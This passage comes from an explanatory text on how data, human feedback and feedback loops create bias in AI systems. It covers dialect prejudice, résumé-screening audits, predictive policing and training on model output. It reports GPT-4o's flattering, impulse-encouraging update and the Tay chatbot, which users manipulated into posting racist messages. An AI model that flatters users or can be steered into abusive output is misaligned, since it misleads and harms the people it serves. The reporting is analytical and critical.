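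The 60–70% figure describes how well the counts predict which words lean towards men or women. It doesn't show how much of the bias the data caused, because the researchers did not retrain either model on different data. The software that labelled gender sometimes relied on clothing and other context, so it may share some stereotypes with the models, which would make the match look closer than it is. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White. Even so, simple counts predict the models' gender associations well, which would be surprising if the data had little to do with them.

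Retraining on altered text gives more direct evidence. In *Pythia* (2023), Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues took saved versions of several language models from shortly before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and repeated the last part of the training. This reduced gender stereotyping on the tests they used. Only the text had changed, so the data caused the change in the models' behaviour. The edit was crude, though, and text with almost no "he" is not a realistic model of fairer writing.

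### Accurate averages and unfair guesses

Some of these associations match real statistics. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues calculated how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations were associated with female words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. One could argue that a model that links nurses with women has learned a fact, and that removing the link would make it less accurate.

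When asked about a whole group, such as what share of nurses are women, a model should give the real figure. But a model that applies the group average to each person will be wrong about everyone who differs from it. If 90% of nurses are women, a translation program that always calls a nurse "she" will be right 90% of the time, but its error rate will be zero for female nurses and 100% for male nurses.

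Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for an engineering job, and half of each group is suitable. Only 10 of the 50 suitable applicants are women, or 20%, but each woman has the same 50% chance of being suitable as each man. A model that marks women down because few engineers are women wrongly treats the share of engineers who are women as if it were the share of women applicants who would make good engineers.

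Using a group average can be unfair to an individual even when the average is relevant to the decision. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a pension plan that required women to contribute more than men because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the statistic, but many women die younger than the average man. The court ruled that the employer could not charge a woman more because of a generalisation about her sex.

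Other associations don't match the facts. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), by Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles, although US census data shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. The apparent age gap was widest for jobs with high status and pay. Nine language models contained the same association.

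The researchers also asked ChatGPT to write and evaluate résumés. The women in its résumés were younger and less experienced than the men, and it gave older men higher ratings. In a separate experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' biases about age and gender, including their hiring preferences. This is evidence that skewed images can affect human judgement, though the participants were not making real hiring decisions.

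### Dialect prejudice after human feedback

A modern language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then tune it, often with human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This can stop a model from making openly racist statements, but associations that these people don't notice may remain.

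*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for latent bias using African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The researchers gave the models pairs of texts, one in the dialect and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer of each was like. One text might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

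The researchers compared the adjectives that the models chose with those that people had chosen for African Americans in studies between 1933 and 2012. The models' associations with the dialect were most similar to the stereotypes from 1933, and were even more negative. GPT-4's strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked it directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

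The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. According to the published version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. When the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English.

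Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback made the models' direct statements about African Americans more positive without reducing the dialect prejudice. This suggests that the prejudice came from the original training text, since developers are unlikely to have trained for it on purpose. But the researchers did not test this by retraining a model on text without the stereotypes. The models they studied are also several generations old, so the results don't establish how current models treat the dialect.

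The trials are useful for detecting an association, but they give little evidence of how often it affects anyone, because courts don't decide guilt by showing a language model one sentence from the defendant. An employer who uses a model to assess written applications or interview transcripts would come closer to the test conditions.

### Résumé-screening experiments

Researchers test a model's hiring decisions by giving it résumés that are identical except for details such as the name. Social scientists have long sent such résumés to real employers. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points.

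Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the same method on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of invented applicants for each, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. A similar test compared male and female names. The table gives the gaps for some of the models, in percentage points:

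| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male applicants. The largest gaps in the other direction were in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or gender.

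Gao and colleagues suggest that tuning first removed the old bias, then overcorrected, and later became more precise. That is a reasonable guess, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, and the models differ in size and training data. Comparing the same model before and after tuning would be a better test. The results are still evidence against the idea that models simply copy employers' past discrimination from their training text, because most of the newer models show the opposite bias.

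Other experiments found a preference for women or minorities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic hiring context produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructing the models not to discriminate did not prevent these gaps.

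The direction of a model's bias can change with the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In both roles, all five estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the average difference was $899.

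The male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", so the researchers ran a further test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

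A model might therefore be more willing to interview women and still suggest paying them less. An audit that looked only at interviews would miss this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored a résumé differently with a name than without one. One model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a name from any of three racial groups than with no name. Comparing two names would not reveal a change that affects both equally.

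### Invented applicants and the Workday case

These experiments are strong evidence that a name can change a model's output, because only the name differs within each pair. They show less clearly why the name has this effect. A name can suggest social class or nationality as well as race, so part of a racial gap may come from those other associations.

These tests are even weaker evidence of harm to real applicants. The researchers wrote the model's instructions themselves, and an employer's software may use different ones, remove names, or combine the model's answer with other scores. Many of the gaps are also small. In the test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 94% of the Black and White pairs received the same decision. But a gap of 2 percentage points among 10,000 applicants would mean about 200 fewer interviews, and if many employers use the same model, an applicant could meet the same bias repeatedly.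 Establishing harm would require records of real applicants, the scores they received, and how employers used those scores. Such records are rare, and Amazon never published any for its abandoned recruiting tool.

A lawsuit against Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to handle job applications, may eventually produce some. Derek Mobley filed it in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claims that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that he says the algorithm kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

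In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims against the company, a decision that *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes as a warning to employers. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

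The June ruling lets the claims proceed because the plaintiffs would have a valid case if their allegations were correct. The court had not yet decided whether Workday's software treated any group unfairly. If the software did, the plaintiffs could win without proving whether the bias came from the training data or somewhere else, because American law can hold a company liable for a screening method that disproportionately excludes a protected group.

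## Interaction bias and feedback loops

The résumés, arrests and captions in the previous sections mostly existed before anyone trained a model on them. Many systems also learn from how people use them. Users can skew this data through what they type, draw or rate. A model can skew it too if its output determines where police patrol or which products a customer sees, because the new data then comes mostly from those places and products. This feedback loop can make a small initial skew last or grow, even if nobody adds new prejudice.

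### Users who supply the data

The excess of sneakers in *Quick, Draw!* was unintentional, since players drew the first shoe that came to mind. Google later released about 50 million of the game's drawings as a public dataset, so any skew left in them could also affect other developers' models.

Some users deliberately corrupted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had built filters and stress-tested the chatbot, but had overlooked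 this kind of attack.

*To predict and serve?* (2016), an article by Kristian Lum and William Isaac mainly about policing, says that users of the message board 4chan flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive tweets, which then became part of its training data. But Microsoft didn't explain the vulnerability, and Tay may have produced some of the messages just by repeating what users wrote. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive conversations of its own. The harm was representational, but it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from training.

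### Whose ratings tune a chatbot

Developers are now more careful about learning from public messages, but they still use people's judgements to tune chatbots. They often fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater will choose. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the rewards for answers $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

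Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high rewards.

Suppose group A supplies 80% of the ratings and group B supplies 20%. In group A, 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, but in group B only 20% do. The pooled share is

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 60\%$$

The blunt answer therefore gets the higher reward, so tuning pushes the chatbot to give it to everyone, although 80% of group B prefer the tactful one. The ratings contain no mistakes, but group B is small and so has little effect on the total, just as a small group has little effect on an error pooled across groups.

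Raters are often few and unrepresentative. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help tune InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The contractors also followed OpenAI's written instructions, so their choices reflected the company's views as well as their own.

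*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to nearly 1,500 opinion-poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that hadn't been tuned on human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The groups whose views the models reflected poorly included people over 65 and widowed people. These results are consistent with tuning shifting a model towards certain groups, but they don't show that the raters caused the shift. The raters' instructions or other training data could have had the same effect.

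Comparing the same models before and after tuning gives better evidence. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* and found that tuning created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, but improved performance in several other languages. Tuning on human preferences can therefore help some groups more than others, though a gap between opinions does not in itself harm anyone.

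### The GPT-4o rollback

Ordinary users' ratings can also change a chatbot already in use. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding approval can also reward flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

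This was OpenAI's early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. The account is good evidence that user feedback can help change a deployed model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests failed partly because they also relied on users' approval. Before the release, the company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users.

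Nothing in OpenAI's account of the rollback suggests that the update treated one group worse than another. But the same mechanism could produce unfairness if, for example, one group rated answers much more often than others or approved of stereotypes about another group.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police forces use the forecasts to plan patrols. Officers then record crimes in the places they patrol, and the software uses these new records for its next forecast.

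In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this process with an urn model. The urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district, and each ball stands for a recorded crime. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day.

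Suppose the two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with 60 balls for district A and 40 for district B, perhaps because police patrolled A more in the past. The next patrol goes to A with a probability of 60%. Officers are equally likely to discover a crime in either district, so the next new record also has a 60% chance of coming from A. The expected share of A after that record is

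$$0.6 \times \frac{61}{101} + 0.4 \times \frac{60}{101} = \frac{60.6}{101} = 60\%$$

The same calculation works for any starting share, so the records don't tend to return to 50/50, however long the police collect them. District A keeps producing more records because it keeps getting more patrols.

The share does move by chance before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. Starting from 60 and 40 balls, the final share of A averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Starting from 6 and 4, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is about 15 points and B has a 25% chance of ending up with more patrols than A. If each district starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely, so two identical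 districts could end up with 90% and 10% of the patrols purely because of where officers found the first few crimes.

The way police use the forecast matters a great deal. If they send every patrol to the district with more records, A gets all of them from the first day. Its count keeps growing while B's stays at 40, so B can never catch up. The table shows what to expect after 900 more records, starting from 60 and 40:

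| How police choose the district | Records in A | Records in B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with equal chances | 510 | 490 | 51% |
| In proportion to the records | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Always the district with more records | 960 | 40 | 96% |

The figures in the second row are averages, and individual runs vary. The rule in the third row would give the same result if A started with 51 records and B with 49. Real forecasting software covers many small areas rather than two districts, but police often use it in a way that resembles this rule. According to Ensign and colleagues, police who use the forecasting product PredPol go each day to the areas where it predicts the most crime.

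Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime also exaggerates small real differences between districts. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52%. But if the districts begin with equal records, B gets half of the patrols and 52% of the new records. Those records raise B's share of patrols, which raises its share of the next records. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols.

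The loop can be very slow, however. If both districts start with 100 records, and the process follows its average path, B has only about 65% of the records after the police have recorded some 150,000 crimes. The loop is faster when the districts differ more or when the software forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California, to simulate two areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed 1% of the old records after each round. Within 1,000 days, essentially all patrols were going to the first area, although it had only 57% of the incidents.

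### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some of the records from places with many patrols. When an officer discovers a crime, the police keep the record with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. If A gets 60% of the patrols, they keep 40% of its records and 60% of B's. Let $x$ be the share of patrols that go to A, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The chances of adding a record from each district are then

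$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so new records arrive in the ratio of $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$, however patrols are currently split. In the example with equal crime, the 60/40 split gradually returns to 50/50. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol has the same effect without discarding any records.

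The correction works only if police patrol both districts at least occasionally. If every patrol goes to A, there are no records from B to keep or reweight. Even with patrols in both, recorded crime is only a proxy for actual crime. If officers on patrol search people more often in A than in B, the corrected records will still be wrong.

Police databases also include crimes that residents report, even in places with no patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the loop but don't eliminate it. For the two Oakland areas, if discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, their equation gives the first area about 60% of the patrols in the long run. The correct share is 57%, so the error is modest compared with the 100% the area would get without resident reports. But this result assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere, and people who distrust the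 police may not call them.

In a simulation, Ensign and colleagues also corrected PredPol's published algorithm by filtering its input, without changing the algorithm. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) objects that such corrections are designed for software trained on arrests, while current systems also use several other sources.

### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

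Lum and Isaac's Oakland study is the best-known application of this idea to a real city. They combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's algorithm to these records and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

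The algorithm only reproduced the skew in the existing records, so this result doesn't involve a loop. Lum and Isaac simulated the loop separately by adding 20% to the number of crimes recorded in a location each time the algorithm targeted it, then feeding these extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen in the targeted places. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols led to extra records, but not whether they do.

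PredPol defended itself in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* by saying that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to applying the Oakland figures to the product. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts themselves, so those records depend less on where officers patrol.

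A field experiment in Los Angeles tested predictive policing for such crimes. In three police divisions between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily map with 20 small target areas. An algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days and a police analyst selected them on the other days, without the officers knowing which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the target areas on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. The ratio of arrests to reported crimes was about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

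Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution, though they disclosed this and the random assignment is a strength. A more important limitation is that the trial tested only whether the algorithm was worse than the analysts, and both could have been equally biased. It also counted arrests but not stops or searches. It was not a good test of a feedback loop either, because the two methods alternated in the same divisions, so any extra crimes that officers recorded on the algorithm's days could also have influenced the analysts' later maps.

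Ranae Jabri used a change in PredPol's software to study the effects of predictive policing. PredPol added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its forecasts, which changed the areas it gave to police, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Policing* (2021), a summary of an early version of Jabri's paper. In the later version, *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), Jabri found that the extra police presence reduced serious property and violent crime. It also had disproportionate racial effects on arrests for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion.

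The fall in crime also matters for the theory, because the urn model assumes that a patrol can only add records to a district. If patrols also prevent burglaries, the district will have fewer reports and the software may send fewer officers next time, which would counteract the loop. The net effect probably depends on the offence, with a runaway loop more likely for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary.

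In a separate investigation, journalists obtained more than 7 million predictions that police received from PredPol between 2018 and 2021, and examined 38 cities and counties. They found, in a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that the software generally targeted neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. But where they had arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. This is evidence of unequal output, but it doesn't support the idea that predictions led to more arrests. Officers may often have ignored the predictions.

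The direction of the skew can vary between cities. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore for 2019 and 2020. Both PredPol's method and simpler maps of crime hot spots produced feedback loops, but when the simulation used all crime records, patrols mostly became concentrated in White neighbourhoods over 300 simulated days. PredPol's method became biased faster, but on average it was still fairer and more accurate than the hot-spot maps. A feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern the records contain, so researchers can't assume that the pattern will always match the one in Oakland's drug arrests.

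### When poorly served users leave

Police can record crimes only where they go, and a company can learn only from the people who use its product. If a speech recogniser makes many mistakes with an accent, people with that accent may stop using it, and the next version will have fewer recordings of them to learn from. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the number of users in group $k$ with the equation

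$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users in round $t$, $R_k$ is the group's error, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of new users. The company retrains the model in each round on data from its current users.

For example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals the model's error rate for that group. If the error rate is 20% for both, each group settles at 5,000 users, because the 1,000 who leave each month are replaced by the 1,000 who join. If a new version of the model has an error rate of 10% for group A and 40% for group B, A grows to 10,000 users and B shrinks to 2,500, so B's share of the data falls from 50% to 20%. A model trained to minimise average error on this data will then favour A even more.

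The company might not notice a problem. The average error among its users falls from 20% to 16% because few of them now belong to the badly served group. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out this effect in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. Satisfaction surveys of current users also omit the people who have left.

The process can start even when the groups are equal in size. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a program has to choose one number for all users, but the ideal number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. Each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal number, and the share of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. With equal groups, the best choice is 0, which is equally good for both. But if chance raises one group's share to 51%, the best choice moves slightly towards that group, more of its members stay, and the imbalance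 grows by about 10% in each round. In a simulated classification task that began with equal groups and similar accuracy, accuracy for one group usually collapsed after about 300 rounds.

Whether equality is unstable depends on how sharply people respond to errors, how many new users arrive, and whether improving the model for one group makes it worse for the other. If a flexible model can serve both groups as well as possible at the same time, a small change in their shares has little effect on how well it serves either, and the loop doesn't start.

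To prevent the collapse, Hashimoto and colleagues changed what training minimises. Instead of the average loss, their method minimises

$$E\left[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\right]$$

where $\ell$ is a user's loss and $\eta$ is a cut-off. Users with a loss below $\eta$ don't count, and those with the largest losses count most. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because a badly served group shows up through its high losses. In the simulated task, this kept accuracy for both groups at about 80%.

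They also tried the method on software that suggests the next word as a person types. They trained versions on different mixes of tweets in African American English and standard American English, then had 1,000 online workers retype tweets with them and asked whether they would keep using the software. For tweets in African American English, the new method raised the share of workers who would keep using it from 70% to 85%. For tweets in standard American English, it lowered the share only slightly. They then used these answers to simulate how the user groups would change over time.

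Workers in this experiment typed in whichever dialect the researchers assigned them and said whether they would stop using the product. Saying so is easier than doing it, and the experiment didn't follow real users of a real product. The results make the loop plausible, but don't show how common it is. Hashimoto and colleagues also acknowledge that mislabelled or malicious data produces high losses too, so the method may concentrate training on errors instead of on a neglected group. In a similar simulated setting, *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) found that narrowing the gap for the minority reduced overall accuracy.

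A model that passes a fairness test before release can still become unfair later, because people respond to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on models that change their own data, reports this finding from several studies. It also describes work showing that measures meant to help a disadvantaged group can harm it in the long run. For example, a bank could approve more applicants from the group, but those who default would have lower credit scores, making it harder for them to borrow again.

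### What a recommender shows

Exposure bias is a feedback loop in which people can click only on what a system shows them. It affects recommendation systems, which choose the songs or products that people see. If an online shop shows only its most-clicked products, those products receive all the new clicks.

This can be unfair to both the people who make the items and the people who choose them. If musicians from one group start with fewer plays, the system may recommend them less and keep them unknown, even if listeners would like their music just as much. Users with unusual tastes may find little that suits them and leave. HackerNoon's *How machine learning models amplify bias during training* cites studies in which recommenders over-represented mainstream tastes and neglected items that users rarely saw. A system can reduce the bias by occasionally showing items at random and by giving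 a click more weight if the item was unlikely to be shown, the same correction as for the patrols.

### Training on the output of other models

Models now write captions, tag photographs and produce much of the text on the web, and developers may collect this material to train new models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens to bias in such a cycle. In each round, the developer adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model to the dataset, then trains a new model on all of it.

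Their example is a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to show which is which. As with the cooks whose gender was unclear, the most accurate strategy is to give the more common answer every time, in this case "nurse". Suppose the dataset has 20,000 photographs, and each round adds 4,000 with the model's labels and 1,000 with correct ones. If the model always answers "nurse", the share of nurses in the data rises from 67% to 72% in one round and approaches 93% in the long run. If it answers "nurse" for a random two thirds of the pictures, it mislabels more people, but the share in the data stays at 67%.

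Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far the bias can grow. Suppose that training adds at most $\delta$ to the bias in its data, and that this amount doesn't increase as the dataset grows. Then the model's bias never exceeds the original bias by more than

$$\frac{m + k}{m}\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points and people label half of the new examples, the bias can grow by at most 4 points, however many rounds there are. If they label only a fifth, the limit is 10 points. Fresh human data and a model that reproduces the proportions in its data therefore both help keep the loop stable.

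The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In a set of small pictures, half of them showing dogs, the share that models labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when models had labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they had labelled half. The result was very different for imSitu, the collection with the cooking photographs. In activities where women were the majority, they made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when models had labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when they had labelled half. In activities where men were the majority, the share labelled as men rose.

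Most of the increase on imSitu happened in the first model, before there was any feedback loop. The limit gave no protection on imSitu because it was 100 points for 80% model labels, with $\delta$ at about 20 points. Neither dataset led to decisions about anyone, and the experiments assumed that model-written labels didn't affect which photographs people took.

Feedback loops don't always amplify bias. When Taori and Hashimoto trained a small language model partly on its own sentences, the share of toxic output stayed at 14.5% if the model picked words at random according to their probabilities. If it searched for the most likely sentence instead, the share fell to 11.5%, but the text became much more repetitive.

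Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, followed several such effects over many generations of models. They found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the first dataset was unbiased. They also simulated a remedy in which developers choose representative batches of training examples, and found that it could reduce the unfairness.

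More recent experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 28,000 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the cycle five times. In one version it completed the openings of real biographies, and in another it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The researchers also tested a milder cycle, in which each round trained a fresh copy of an earlier model instead of continuing with the latest one.

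They measured bias by asking the model to choose between two professions for a real biography, and comparing how often it was right for men and women. Higher numbers in the table mean larger gaps:

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, completed openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
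| Fresh copy, completed openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh copy, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew after the first round in every version. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before the model's general abilities clearly decline, and that restarting from a fresh copy partly prevents this. The second conclusion holds for completed openings, but with whole biographies the fresh copies ended with a larger gap. In the version where the gap grew and then shrank, the model's accuracy at choosing professions also fell from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell to about the level of random guessing. A gap can shrink because a model gets worse for everyone, so the final figure of 13.5 is not evidence that the model became fairer.

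None of these cycles added new human writing after the start, which Taori and Hashimoto found to be important. Developers of large models also filter their data and tune the trained model. The experiment is a warning about careless reuse of a model's output, but it doesn't show that current chatbots are becoming more biased in this way.

### People who pick up a model's bias

If people adopt a model's bias, they would pass it on in the data they produce, so filtering out model-written data would not fully prevent a feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether people adopt a model's bias in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

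In one experiment, participants briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" in about 53% of cases. A neural network trained on these noisy answers said "sad" about 65% of the time, amplifying the slight tendency much as the image models did when a cook's gender was unclear. Other participants gave their own judgement, then saw the network's answer and could change their minds. Over time, they became more likely to judge faces as sad even before they saw the network's answer. The effect was larger than when people saw other people's answers, and participants often underestimated how much the network had influenced them.

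Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment on a social stereotype. They showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of them of White men. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants chose which of several people was most likely to be a financial manager. White men's share of the choices rose from about 32% to 38%.

The influence can also be beneficial, since people who worked with an accurate system made better judgements. The participants used the systems only briefly, on tasks with no consequences, so the experiments don't show how long the effects last or whether they would change a real hiring decision. Glickman and Sharot showed that a model can amplify a human bias and that people can then adopt it, but they didn't train a new model on the changed judgements to see whether the bias would grow again.

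## Finding which bias is at work and choosing a repair

Missing people, wrong labels and feedback loops produce similar gaps in error rates, but each needs a different repair. In Suresh and Guttag's story of the two engineers, extra data fixed the heart-attack model but did not help the hiring model. A developer who finds a gap should therefore look for its cause before choosing a repair. Five tests can help. The first mostly involves counting records, while the last needs data from a system already in use.

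### Five tests

The easiest test is to compare the dataset with the people the model will serve. A hospital, for example, should compare the dataset with its own patients, who may differ from the national population. The comparison should cover outcomes within each group as well as the number of people. In the invented benefits file described earlier, both groups had 115 records, but one group's fraudulent claims were four times as likely to enter the file as its honest ones. The agency would need a random sample of claims to discover this.

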